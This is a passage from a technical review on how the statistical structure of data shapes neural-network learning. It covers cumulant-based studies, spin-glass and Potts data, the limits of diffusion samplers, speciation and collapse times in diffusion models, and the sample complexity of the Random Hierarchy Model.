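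A weighted sum of pixels can have heavy tails even when no single pixel dominates it. If half the images in a collection have twice the contrast of the other half, the sum follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve. After rescaling to variance 1, the average of its fourth power is about 4.1, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, and adding more pixels doesn't change this. Extreme pixel values are a separate problem because they can make a few terms dominate the sum. The theorem of Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues excludes them by requiring the average fourth power of each pixel to stay bounded.

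*Gaussian Universality in Neural Network Dynamics with Generalized Structured Input Distributions* (Bae and Jeong, 2024) tested clustered data in the hidden manifold model, with D = 500 and N = 1,000, by drawing the latent coordinates from a mixture of 2 or 16 Gaussians with centres between −α and α. Training followed the Gaussian prediction for α up to 0.1. For larger α it deviated from the prediction, and the gap grew as training continued. Rescaling each latent coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 brought the curves back to the prediction, so most of the gap came from the changed means and variances, which a Gaussian theory can in principle include. But this is a mild test of clustering, because the labels came from a random teacher and did not depend on which cluster a point belonged to.

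When the label does depend on a non-Gaussian feature, training aligns the weights with it. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) showed this with a single neuron. Two of the neuron's inputs were the coordinates of a point drawn from one of two rectangles, one for each class, and the rest were Gaussian noise. A straight line separates the rectangles perfectly. The Gaussian theory predicted the neuron's error only early in training. The neuron eventually reached zero error, while one trained on Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances settled at an imperfect boundary.

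### Simple statistics first

A calculation explains the order of events in this example. At first, the neuron's weights point along the difference between the two class means. The weights then also depend on how each class spreads around its mean, which gives Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method. The next correction comes from the fourth-order cumulant, and here it moves the boundary towards the perfect one. Cumulants of order three and above measure correlations that means and covariances do not capture, and they are all zero for a Gaussian.

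Refinetti and colleagues conjectured that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, generally use low-order statistics before higher-order ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) had reported a similar finding, that training begins with an essentially linear classifier. The two ideas differ because the single neuron's boundary stays linear throughout training, and only the statistics that determine its direction become more complex.

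To test the conjecture on deep networks, they made three imitations of CIFAR10. The crudest was drawn from one Gaussian per class, with that class's mean and covariance, and its pictures look like coloured blurs. The second came from ten image generators, one trained on each class. The third, which was the most realistic, came from a diffusion model. They trained a ResNet18 on each imitation and on CIFAR10 itself, always from the same starting weights, and tested it on real CIFAR10 images.

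The network trained on Gaussian blurs matched the one trained on real photographs for about 50 training steps. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with the class-by-class generators and about 2,000 with the diffusion model. The same ordering appeared in other convolutional networks and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It also appeared in a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, so small random starting weights do not explain it.

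The experiment shows that test accuracy early in training depends only on class means and covariances. What happens later is less clear. No distribution has, for example, a nonzero third-order cumulant and zeros at every higher order, so researchers cannot build imitation datasets that add cumulants one order at a time. The two more realistic datasets probably also differ from CIFAR10 in their third- and fourth-order cumulants, yet training on them matched training on CIFAR10 for a long time. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant matters at a given stage.

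The attention heads that Sagitova and colleagues studied learn in a similar order. They learn the part of a signal that shifts the mean before the part that changes only the covariance and higher-order statistics.

### The price of higher-order correlations

In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) report that removing higher-order statistics from the CIFAR10 training images lowered the test accuracy of deep networks by up to 65 percentage points. They asked how many examples a network needs to learn from such statistics when means and covariances don't help.

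The spiked cumulant model has two classes. In the first, all N inputs are independent Gaussian noise. The second differs only along one hidden direction, called the spike. To generate an example of the second class, the model shifts Gaussian noise a fixed distance forwards or backwards along the spike, depending on a coin flip, and then rescales that direction so that its variance returns to 1. β is the variance that the coin flip adds before rescaling.

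At β = 3, the distribution along the spike has two bumps, at about ±0.87, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, the same as for the noise class, but the average fourth power is about 1.9 instead of 3. A Gaussian stand-in for this dataset has two identical classes, so it predicts a student error of 50% regardless of the number of training examples.

With unlimited computing time, one could try every possible spike and keep the one that best explains the data. Székely and colleagues proved that reliable detection needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to N. They ran the exhaustive search for small N, and its success rate rose steeply at around that number of examples. They drew each of the spike's N components as +1 or −1, so there are 2ᴺ candidates, and the search soon becomes impractical as N grows.

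For algorithms whose running time grows only as a power of N, the number of examples required rises to about N². This bound depends on an unproved conjecture that if no low-degree polynomial of the data can distinguish the classes, then no fast algorithm can. Ignoring constant factors, a fast algorithm would need about 600,000 examples instead of 784 for images the size of MNIST digits. The gap is much smaller for the binary perceptron, where the efficient algorithm needs only about 20% more examples than the minimum.

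In simulations, two-layer networks learned to separate the classes with a number of examples proportional to N², which is about as few as the conjecture allows. With that many examples, random-feature models, a standard example of lazy training, did no better than guessing. These models keep their first layer fixed at random values and train only the output. The fixed layer has almost no chance of containing a direction close to the spike, whereas a network that learns features can turn its first-layer weights towards it.

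The N² scaling applies when classes differ only in their higher-order correlations. Photographs of different classes also differ in their means and covariances, and a network trained on them can start by learning those differences.

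## Samples from Ising models and spin glasses

The variables in a spin system act on one another directly, whereas the pixels in the hidden manifold model are correlated because they share latent coordinates. To generate data, a physicist fixes the couplings between the spins, which are the known structure, and then draws configurations from the Boltzmann distribution to serve as training examples. A coupling J contributes −J to the energy when its two spins agree and +J when they differ, so positive couplings favour agreement and negative ones favour opposition.

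Three spins with couplings +1, +1 and −1 are frustrated, meaning that no configuration satisfies all three pairs. Six of the eight configurations satisfy two pairs and have energy −1. The other two satisfy none and have energy +3. At temperature 1 their weights are e and e⁻³, and the weights of all eight configurations add up to 16.41, so each low-energy configuration has a probability of 0.166 and each of the others 0.003. If all three couplings were +1, the two aligned configurations would each have a probability of 0.474.

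Frustration also makes the couplings harder to infer. Two spins with a coupling of +1 agree 88% of the time when they are alone, but only 66% of the time in this triangle, because their couplings to the third spin favor disagreement. A learner that sees only configurations therefore can't infer a coupling from the statistics of a single pair.

### Slow sampling and planted configurations

In *How Path Integral Diffusion Decides a Finite Spin Glass*, Chertkov (2026) computed exact probabilities for spin glasses of up to 24 spins by listing all their configurations, almost 17 million for the largest. Each additional spin doubles the work, so physicists use Monte Carlo methods for larger systems. Gibbs sampling, one such method, redraws the spins one at a time. If h is the sum of a spin's neighbours, each multiplied by its coupling to that spin, the new value is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h/T)).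 After enough sweeps through the system, the configurations follow the Boltzmann distribution.

Reaching that point can take an extremely long time. In a cold magnet, a sampler that changes one spin at a time can get from mostly +1 to mostly −1 only through evenly mixed configurations, which are exponentially rare. Flipping every spin at once solves this problem for a magnet, but a spin glass has many separate low-energy valleys, and no such simple move leads from one to the next. In a large family of glass models, the time Monte Carlo needs grows without limit as the temperature falls to a value T_d. Physicists conjecture that no efficient method can sample these models below T_d.

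Planting gets around this by drawing the configuration before the couplings. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, where every pair of spins has a random coupling, the physicist first draws a configuration x by tossing coins, then sets the coupling between spins i and j to a random number plus a small amount proportional to xᵢxⱼ. *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (Ghio, Dandi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the result is statistically equivalent to drawing the couplings first and then sampling a configuration, if the temperature is high enough. In some other glasses the equivalence extends below T_d, so planting provides a typical configuration that Monte Carlo could not find.

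Planting provides only one configuration for each set of couplings. That is enough to check an algorithm against a known answer, but not to train a network on samples from a single glass. If the term that plants the configuration is strong, the planted configuration stands out from the others, and finding it becomes an inference problem, much like recovering a teacher network's weights.

### Recovering the couplings

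A Boltzmann machine is a neural network whose weights are the couplings of a spin system. In the teacher-student setup, a teacher machine with known couplings generates configurations, and a student machine learns from them without labels. The student repeatedly compares the correlation between each pair of spins in the data with the correlation in its own samples, and raises the coupling if the correlation in the data is larger. If every spin is visible and the data are unlimited, the correlations match only when the student has the teacher's couplings. The student needs new samples after every update, so learning is also slow for spin glasses that are slow to sample.

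The pseudo-likelihood method trains the student to predict each spin from all the others, using the same formula as Gibbs sampling, and needs no samples from the student. The formula for each spin involves only that spin's couplings, so the problem splits into one logistic regression per spin.

Many transformers learn in a similar way, by filling in masked words. *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2023) showed that the two methods are the same for a simplified attention layer.

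Rende and colleagues took their data from a Potts model, in which each spin takes one of several values, called colours. Sites i and j with colours a and b contribute −JᵢⱼUₐᵦ to the energy, where J describes which sites interact and U how compatible two colours are. To imitate proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, they chose 20 colours and 20 sites. Each entry of J was 0 or 1, and the entries of U were drawn from a normal distribution. They set the temperature so that two sequences differed at about 30% of their sites, which is typical of a protein family. They then generated 3,000 sequences by Gibbs sampling, with 10,000 sweeps between saved sequences.

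If site i is masked, the probability that it has colour a is proportional to the exponential of Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ U(a, sⱼ)/T, where sⱼ is the colour of site j. In a factored attention layer, the attention weight Aᵢⱼ depends only on the two positions, and the value V depends only on the colour. The layer's predicted probability for colour a is proportional to the exponential of Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V(a, sⱼ). The two expressions are identical if A = J/T and V = U. In the experiment, a single factored layer reached the lowest possible loss and recovered the table of couplings.

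An ordinary attention layer adds a vector for the position to a vector for the colour and computes everything from the sum. Its attention weights therefore depend on the colours, although the couplings do not. A standard transformer with one such layer did not reach the lowest possible loss and recovered the couplings only roughly. One with three layers predicted better, but its couplings were spread over several nonlinear steps that there is no simple way to combine into one table. Rende and colleagues varied how much position and colour were mixed and found the lowest loss when the two were completely separate.

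The exact recovery holds only in the limit of many sequences and for interactions between pairs of sites. Softmax attention weights are also positive and add up to 1 for each site, so they can match J only if its entries share one sign and every site has the same total coupling. A spin glass, which has couplings of both signs, would need a layer without the softmax.

Rende and colleagues also used the replica method to calculate a learning curve for a version with Gaussian variables, a squared error and no softmax. The test loss rises with the number of sequences until there are as many sequences as sites, then falls. The curve has the peak of double descent but not the first descent. The noise behind the peak comes from the randomness of the masked spin, which no student can predict. In simulations on the Potts data, the curve had the same shape but peaked at a different number of sequences.

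Rende and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Nicholas Bhattacharya and colleagues that one factored layer handled protein sequences as well as a deep transformer and much better than one ordinary layer. If pairs of fixed positions account for most of the structure in a protein family, the Potts calculation explains why the factored layer did so well.

### Where neural samplers get stuck

Spin glasses are also a demanding test for generative models, since physicists know which spin glasses Monte Carlo can sample. Ghio and colleagues asked whether a network could produce correct samples, assuming that the distribution is known and that the network denoises as well as any efficient algorithm can.

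At each denoising step, a diffusion model uses the best estimate of the clean configuration given the noisy one. Flow models use the same estimate but add no randomness. An autoregressive model fixes one spin at a time, each time inferring something about the remaining spins from those already fixed. All three methods sample by solving a long series of denoising problems, and one intractable problem is enough to spoil the result.

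The three-spin model shows how this happens. Its energy is a sum over triples of variables with random couplings, and in the simplest version the variables are continuous. Let r be the ratio of signal to noise, which rises from zero to infinity during generation, and q the overlap between the denoiser's guess and the clean configuration. In a large system, q satisfies

q/(1 − q) = 3q²/(2T²) + r.

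The best efficient denoiser known, a message-passing algorithm, starts from q = 0 and increases q until it reaches the smallest solution. When T is above 2/3, there is only one solution for each r, and q grows smoothly as the noise disappears. At T = 0.64 and r = 0.1, there are three solutions. The largest, q ≈ 0.53, describes the best possible denoiser, but the algorithm stops at the smallest, q ≈ 0.18, which is a metastable state, as in the binary perceptron.

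Monte Carlo samples the original glass without any noisy observation, so the equation at r = 0 determines whether it is efficient. That equation has a nonzero solution only below T = √(3/8), or about 0.61. Between T = 0.61 and 0.67, Monte Carlo can therefore sample the glass efficiently, but a diffusion model can't.

Ghio and colleagues found the same pattern in the three-spin model with ±1 variables and in bicolouring. In bicolouring, each point is given one of two colours, and each of many random groups of points must contain both. The task gets harder as the number of groups per point rises.

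| Model | Monte Carlo samples efficiently | Diffusion and flow | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-spin, continuous | T above 0.61 | T above 0.67 | T above 0.71 |
| Three-spin, ±1 | T above 0.68 | T above 0.74 | T above 0.76 |
| Bicolouring | fewer than 9.5 groups per point | fewer than 8.4 | fewer than 8.4 |

Diffusion and autoregressive samplers can also outperform Monte Carlo, as they probably do in sparse matrix estimation. In this problem, a planted vector consists mostly of zeros, with a few entries of +1 or −1. The sampler receives a noisy table of the products of the vector's entries and has to draw vectors consistent with the table. With 8% nonzero entries, diffusion and autoregressive samplers meet no metastable state as long as the noise is below a known threshold. Monte Carlo probably needs even less noise, because it moves between configurations and gets stuck in glassy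 valleys that have little to do with the planted vector. The neural samplers avoid these valleys by working with the probabilities of individual entries. The evidence against Monte Carlo comes from related problems, and Ghio and colleagues did not compute its threshold for this one.

These limits concern infinitely large systems in which any spin can interact with any other, and it is only a conjecture that no efficient denoiser escapes the metastable state. If only nearby spins interact, a small droplet of the better state can form and spread, so Ghio and colleagues don't expect denoising to be exponentially hard there. The results show that even an ideally trained generative model can be unable to sample some distributions, but they aren't evidence that photographs are among them.

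### When a sample commits to a class

Biroli and Mézard (2023), in *Generative diffusion in very large dimensions*, used the Curie-Weiss model, the simplest model of a magnet, for which the whole generation process can be calculated. All pairs of its N spins have the same coupling. Below the transition temperature, the data fall into two classes, with average spin +m and −m. The noising process multiplies each spin by e^(−t) and adds Gaussian noise whose variance approaches 1 as t grows. Generation reverses this process, from large t to t = 0.

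A noisy sample has no recognisable class while t is large. The signal summed over all N spins is N·m·e^(−t), and the noise is about √N. They are comparable when e^(−t) is about 1/√N, or t ≈ ½ ln N. For 10,000 spins this is t ≈ 4.6, when the signal in each spin has shrunk to 1% of its original size. The sum of the spins then gives useful information about the class, although no single spin does.

Biroli and Mézard described the generation process by one number, μ, the sum of the noisy spins divided by √N. If the two classes are equally common, μ moves like a particle buffeted by noise in the landscape

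V(μ) = μ²/2 − 2 ln cosh(m√N e^(−t) μ).

At large t the landscape has one valley. As t falls, the valley splits in two, and the barrier between them grows until the sample can no longer cross it. A magnet cooled through its transition becomes magnetized in one direction in much the same way.

If one class is more common than the other, the diffusion model has to learn the proportion from a very weak signal. The force that produces the correct proportion is of order 1/√N for each spin, and the error in estimating that force from P examples is about 1/√P, so learning the proportion requires P to be much larger than N. Far fewer examples are enough to generate typical configurations of each class, so a model can generate these in the wrong proportions. By contrast, counting how many of 100 configurations belong to each class would measure a 60–40 split to within about five percentage points,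 whatever the size of the system.

Generation in this model has two phases. In the first, the sample picks a class, and this phase depends on little besides the existence of two classes. *Optimizing Noise Schedules of Generative Models in High Dimensions* (2025) compares Curie-Weiss data with a mixture of two Gaussian clouds and finds that, in the limit of many variables, the first phase is the same for both, apart from a constant factor. Whether the variables are ±1 or continuous matters only in the second phase.

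In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024), Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues extended the calculation to data whose distribution is unknown. They call the commitment to a class "speciation". Let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. If that direction separates two classes, noise hides the difference between them when Λe^(−2t) is about 1, so the speciation time is t = ½ ln Λ.

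They tested this on pairs of image classes, such as pandas and seashores from ImageNet. They copied a partly generated sample, let the two copies continue with independent noise, and used a classifier to check whether both ended in the same class. This should happen in half of cases for copies made long before the commitment time, and always for copies made long after it. The predicted times were 0.56 for ImageNet at 16 by 16 pixels, 1.02 for MNIST, 1.25 for ImageNet at 32 by 32, 1.41 for CIFAR10 and 2.05 for LSUN, a set of scene photographs. For all five datasets, the share of pairs ending in the same class rose from 50% to 100% around the predicted time, and the curves nearly coincided when time was divided by the predicted value.

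This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the theory uses nothing from the trained network, but weaker evidence for the exact times. The theory assumes a very large Λ, while the actual values lay between 3 and 61, and the choice of 1 on the right-hand side is a convention. Using 2 instead would shift every predicted time by 0.35, more than half the predicted time for the smallest ImageNet pictures.

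### Collapse onto a training example

A diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly can generate nothing new. By the end, every sample turns into one of the training examples. Biroli and colleagues calculated when a sample becomes tied to a particular example. Noise surrounds each training example with a ball of possible noisy versions. While t is large, the balls overlap and together fill the same region as the noisy versions of all possible data. As t falls the balls shrink, and at the collapse time their total volume becomes too small to fill that region. For two Gaussian clusters with variance σ² in every direction, this happens at

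t = ½ ln(1 + σ²/(P^(2/N) − 1)).

With N = 784, σ = 1 and P = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, a sample settles into a class at about t = 3.3 and collapses onto a training example at about t = 1.8. Halving the collapse time would take about 10³¹ examples, which is a version of the curse of dimensionality for generative models. The calculation treats the training examples as the energy levels of the random energy model, a simplified spin glass ("Random grammars with unequal rule weights"). The collapse corresponds to that model freezing into a few low-energy states.

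To observe the collapse in practice, Biroli and colleagues had to use small training sets of 200 LSUN images and 2,000 ImageNet images. With more images, their network could not reproduce the sharp peaks around individual examples. They measured the collapse time by checking when copied samples ended at the same training image, and by recording when the nearest training image last changed. The two measurements agreed with each other and with the theory.

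Practical image generators avoid the collapse because they learn a smoother function than the one that fits the training set perfectly. The theory of perfect fitting explains what they must avoid, but not why the smoother function produces good new images. Biroli and colleagues warn that smoothing may cause problems early in generation, when a small error can change the proportions of the classes.

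*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) extends both times to models that keep every variable at +1 or −1 and add noise by flipping spins at random. When the noise level β is constant, each spin flips with probability β/2 at each step, and the commitment time is ln Λ/(2β) steps. Experiments with trained models supported the predicted commitment time on black-and-white MNIST digits and the predicted collapse time on film descriptions from the MovieLens database. The result matters because text is also discrete, although data with two classes of independent spins are very different from text.

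The commitment time appears to be easier to change than the collapse time. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that when two diffusion processes are coupled, as for pictures with sound, the strength of the coupling shifts the commitment time. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) adds circulating forces to the noising process. A broad class of these forces can change the commitment time but does not change the criterion for collapse.

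### Many decisions in a row

Photographs fall into more than two classes, which have subclasses. The low-energy configurations of spin glasses similarly form groups within groups. Two papers from November 2026 use this structure to study how a diffusion model makes several decisions.

Chertkov tracked the exact probabilities of every class in Sherrington-Kirkpatrick glasses and in sparse glasses where each spin has three neighbours. Reversing all the spins of a glass leaves its energy unchanged, so its configurations form two mirror-image halves. A sample first settled into one half, then into a group of valleys within it. In a magnet on the same network of spins, a sample also settled into one half, but that half contained no separate groups.

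When a class divides into two equal parts, the sample contains half the information about which part it will end up in at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.044/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix within that class. This is the rule of Biroli and colleagues with a more precise constant, applied again at each level. In one glass of 24 spins, λ was 13.5 for the division between mirror-image states and 4.9 and 4.0 for the next two levels, which gives ratios of 0.08, 0.21 and 0.26. The last two divisions merge into one because the ratio has to grow about 25-fold for the information about a division to rise from 10% to 90%. At 16 spins, samples went through 2.6 divisions on average, but in only 1.5 distinct events. Small trained networks went through the same sequence.

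Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes*, found a much longer sequence of decisions in a random energy landscape over infinitely many continuous variables. A sample settles into ever smaller branches of a tree of states, and if the landscape is rough enough, the first and last steps occur at noise levels that differ by orders of magnitude. The two results are compatible, because Chertkov also found that the mirror choice and the glassy decision move further apart in larger and colder systems. But 24 spins are too few to show whether a glass would produce the full cascade.

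Garnier-Brun and colleagues think that natural data probably also form clusters within clusters, and that a trained model's errors occur mostly at the boundaries between branches. They derived the cascade and the role of the boundaries for their landscape but have not yet tested either on images.

### What pairwise couplings leave out

Suppose three spins are random except that their product is always +1. Any two of them behave like independent coin tosses, so every pair correlation is zero. A Boltzmann machine with only pairwise couplings would model the spins as independent, and a factored attention layer would predict a masked spin correctly only half the time, even though the other two spins determine it. The three-spin model has interactions of this kind, but the Ising and Potts models used for recovering couplings do not.

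Natural images contain many higher-order correlations, and deep networks lost much of their accuracy when Székely and colleagues removed these from the training images. Pairwise spin models have somewhat more structure than the altered images, because ±1 variables with pairwise couplings are not Gaussian and have higher-order correlations. However, the pairwise couplings determine all of these correlations, so a network has no separate rule to discover. Rende and colleagues expect that learning interactions among three or more sites will require additional layers.

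Text also differs from Potts data in that related words can appear at different positions, whereas the same pairs of sites interact in every Potts sequence. Fixed interactions are a reasonable description of aligned proteins, in which a given position always refers to the same part of the molecule. In a sentence, adding a word at the beginning shifts the subject and verb to new positions, but they must still agree. Only attention weights that depend on the words can follow this relation as it moves. The advantage of factored attention on Potts data is therefore little evidence of which kind of attention suits language.

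The hierarchy in a spin glass also differs from the hierarchy in a sentence or a photograph, because it sorts whole configurations into groups. Within a single sentence, words form phrases and phrases form clauses, and within a single photograph, parts form objects. An Ising or Potts model has no hidden variable that stands for a phrase or an object, so researchers can't use it to study how a network might discover one.

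## Classification with the Random Hierarchy Model

Unlike spin systems, the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) has hidden parts. It is a context-free grammar in which a class label produces a short string of high-level symbols, each of these produces a string of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the bottom level, which is the input. The network receives only the input and must predict the class. If the input were a picture, the class might be "dog", the next level its head and body, the level below that its ears and eyes, and the bottom level the edges that outline them.

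Five numbers specify the model. It has n_c classes and L levels of symbols, and each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Every class, and every symbol above the bottom level, has m production rules, each of which replaces it with a string of s symbols from the next level down. The input therefore has d = sᴸ symbols. The rules are drawn at random once and stay fixed for the whole dataset. Each example is generated by starting from a class and choosing one of the m rules with equal probability at each replacement. No two symbols on a level can produce the same string, so each string has only one parent. Strings with the same parent are called synonyms.

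An example is a small grammar with two classes, A and B, and parameters s = 2, L = 2, v = 3 and m = 2. Its hidden symbols are p, q and r, and its input symbols are x, y and z.

| Symbol | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | pq | rp |
| B | qq | pr |
| p | xy | zz |
| q | yx | zx |
| r | xx | yz |

To generate an example of class A, a coin toss first chooses between pq and rp. Suppose it selects rp, then a second toss turns r into yz and a third turns p into xy. The example is the input yzxy with the label A. Three tosses determine each input, so each class has 2³ = 8 inputs, and the grammar produces 16 of the 81 possible strings of four symbols. In general there are n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)) inputs, where the exponent is the number of replacements needed to generate one.

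Anyone who knows the rules can apply them in reverse to find that yz comes from r, xy comes from p, and rp comes from A. A network has to learn to do this without being given the rules or any of the hidden symbols.

Elchanan Mossel studied classification tasks of this kind in 2016, and Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2018 that an algorithm based on repeated clustering can learn them. Cagnetta and colleagues added the random choice of rules. As in a spin glass, this randomness lets researchers calculate typical behavior, including how many examples a network needs.

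### How many examples reveal the synonyms

In the small grammar, inputs that begin with xx or yz always belong to class A, those that begin with yx or zx always belong to B, and those that begin with xy or zz are equally likely to belong to either. These three sets of pairs are the three groups of synonyms, so a learner can find the groups by counting how often each pair occurs in each class. Replacing every pair with the name of its group shortens the input from four symbols to two, and repeating the procedure gives the class. In a deeper grammar, each round shortens the input by a factor of s, and the learner finds the class after L rounds.

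In a larger grammar, most strings occur in every class, with only slightly different frequencies. The learner needs enough examples to tell these differences from chance. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated how many by comparing the differences in frequency (the signal) with the random variation due to sampling (the noise).

The signal comes from the random rules. For a given class and position in the input, the model chooses among m rules L times on the way down from the class to the string at that position. These mᴸ sequences of choices lead to mv possible strings, so on average mᴸ/(mv) sequences produce a given string. The random rules make the actual number differ between classes. If the sequences were independent, the relative variation of this number would be (mᴸ/(mv))^(−1/2), by the central limit theorem.

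The noise comes from the limited training set. Of P examples, only about P/(n_c·m·v) belong to a given class and contain a given string at a given position. The relative fluctuation of that count is (P/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2).

Synonyms become recognisable when the noise has fallen to the size of the signal. Setting the two expressions equal gives the sample complexity

P* = n_c·mᴸ.

The number of possible strings, mv, affects signal and noise in the same way, so the vocabulary size v cancels. Cagnetta and colleagues also did the calculation without assuming independence and got the same result for large m and n_c.

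With s = 2, L = 3 and m = n_c = v = 8, the input has eight symbols. There are 8³ = 512 sequences of choices and 64 possible pairs, so on average eight sequences lead to each pair. The signal is therefore 1/√8, or 35%, so a particular pair typically changes the probability of a class by about four percentage points from its average of 12.5%. With P = 4,096 examples, each pair occurs about eight times per class at a given place, so the noise is also 35%. The grammar can produce 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, different inputs, so the network needs only one in 4,096 of them. With a fourth level, P* would be eight times as large, or 32,768, while the number of possible inputs would be squared, to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

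In terms of the input dimension d, P* equals n_c·d^(ln m/ln s), which is n_c·d³ in this case. The number of examples needed therefore grows polynomially with d, not exponentially, so the task avoids the curse of dimensionality.

The Random Hierarchy Model has none of the classical kinds of structure. In this example, every string of eight symbols is a possible input, so the data do not lie near a low-dimensional surface. Changing one symbol can change the class, so the task is not smooth. The class also depends on all eight symbols, not on a few combinations of them.

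### Which networks follow the law

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, whose filters each covered one string of s symbols. They recorded how many training examples it took to bring the test error below a tenth of the error from random guessing. This number stayed close to n_c·mᴸ as they varied the depth of the grammar, the vocabulary size, the number of rules and the number of classes. Deep fully connected networks, whose architecture does not encode which symbols belong together, needed about sᴸ times as many examples. Since sᴸ is the input dimension d, the number of examples they needed still grows as a power of d.

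Networks with only two layers did much worse. On grammars with two levels, the number of examples they needed was proportional to the number of possible inputs, even though they were held to a far more lenient criterion, an error rate 70% of that from guessing. They had to see a substantial fraction of all inputs, which is infeasible when inputs are long.

Cagnetta and colleagues also found that depth alone was not enough when they trained deep convolutional networks in the lazy regime. With few examples, these did as well as networks that learn features, because lazy convolutional networks can also exploit correlations between local strings and the class. But they can't build new symbols from those strings, and their error remained well above zero even when the training set contained nearly every possible input.

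To test whether the successful networks had learned which strings were synonyms, the researchers replaced the strings in an input with randomly chosen synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. They divided this change by the typical difference in activity between two unrelated inputs. A ratio near 1 means that exchanging synonyms changes the layer's activity about as much as switching to an unrelated input, and 0 means that it has no effect. In the second layer, the ratio dropped from about 1 to about 0 as the training set grew past P*. The curves for different grammars coincided when plotted against P/(n_c·mᴸ).

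This invariance generally cannot appear before the second layer. With v = m = 8 and s = 2, a linear unit has 16 weights for a pair of symbols, but they would have to satisfy 56 equations for the unit to ignore which synonym is present. In a network trained on the grammar with a predicted sample complexity of 4,096, the second layer became insensitive to exchanges of the lowest-level synonyms, the third layer to exchanges one level up, and the fourth to those at the top.

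All of this happened at about the same training set size, because the lowest level takes the most examples to learn. Symbols higher in the tree are closer to the label and correlate more strongly with it. Once a network has grouped the lowest-level strings, the remaining task is an RHM with one fewer level, and the network already has more than enough examples to learn it.

Cagnetta and colleagues showed how gradient descent finds the groups of synonyms in a simplified network. The network receives one string of the input and has a single layer of hidden units that all start with the same weights. The first training step changes each unit's response to a string by a random combination of the string's counts in the different classes. Apart from noise, synonyms have the same counts, so they produce the same response. An algorithm that alternates such steps with explicit clustering needs only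 about √n_c·mᴸ examples, or 1,448 instead of 4,096 in the worked case, because comparing the frequencies in all classes at once makes the signal easier to detect. Whether ordinary training can be as efficient is an open question.

### A hierarchy that deep networks cannot learn

If counting makes the task learnable, the task should become unlearnable when the counts contain no information about the class. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with rules that make every string, at every level and position, equally common in all classes. The data were still hierarchical and the networks' filters still matched the hierarchy, but deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The failure was clearest for vocabularies of more than two symbols.

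With two classes, two symbols and two rules per symbol, this task is the parity problem, in which the label depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd. As with the three spins whose product is always +1, no smaller part of the input gives any information about the label.

This control experiment shows that deep networks need the lowest-level features to carry partial information about the class, even when the data are hierarchical and the architecture matches. For example, an ear in a photograph makes "dog" more likely and "truck" less likely, even before the network has learned to recognize heads. Random rules almost always provide such information, because the correlations between features and classes would cancel exactly only by coincidence.

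### A proof for training one layer at a time

The signal-to-noise argument predicts when synonyms become detectable, but it does not prove that a deep network will detect them at every level. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for convolutional networks that learn one layer at a time, starting at the bottom.

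The procedure trains each layer on only the first string of its level. The layer applies a large set of fixed random functions to the string and learns linear weights that predict the label from their outputs. After training, the layer's output is close to the probability of each class given that string. Synonyms have identical class probabilities, so the output can represent the hidden parent symbol even though the network never identifies that symbol. Because the same rules apply everywhere in the input, the trained layer can also process the other strings, and its outputs become the input of the next layer.

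Each stage is lazy on its own, but the stack learns the hierarchy because each stage starts from what the one below it has learned. The proof shows that small errors, the main danger, do not grow from layer to layer, because the random functions turn clearly separated inputs into nearly perpendicular ones, which restores the distinction between strings at each stage.

The number of examples required is mᴸ times factors that grow much more slowly. The proof assumes that strings with different parents have sufficiently different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues verified this assumption for random rules, with a mild restriction on how they are drawn, in grammars where m, v and s grow slowly with the input length. The result does not cover ordinary training, in which all layers change together. So far, only the heuristic argument and the experiments support the claim that shallow networks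 need exponentially many examples.

### An estimate for real images

Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR10, which has 10 classes. They assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per symbol, which gives a P* between about 10³ and 3 × 10⁴. That range is comparable to the number of examples modern networks need.

The agreement is weak evidence because the values of m and L are guesses. Nobody has measured either for photographs, and it is not clear that either has a single value. The same range of m gives 250 to 2,250 examples with two levels and 6,250 to about 500,000 with four, so the formula could fit almost any measured number.

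The learning curves also differ in shape. In the RHM, the error stays high until P approaches P* and then drops steeply, whereas on natural data it usually falls gradually, as a power law. One likely reason is that natural data contain both common and rare features. In the RHM, all rules are equally likely, so no valid example is rarer than another (*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, 2026). Unequal rule frequencies can spread learning over many training set sizes (*Next-token prediction on hierarchical data*).

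### Blank symbols and small deformations

A slightly stretched picture of a dog still shows a dog. Networks trained on CIFAR10 differ in how much such smooth deformations change their output relative to random noise. Across common architectures, less sensitive networks have lower test errors, and sensitivity falls as the training set grows. The RHM can't reproduce this because each of its symbols has a fixed position.

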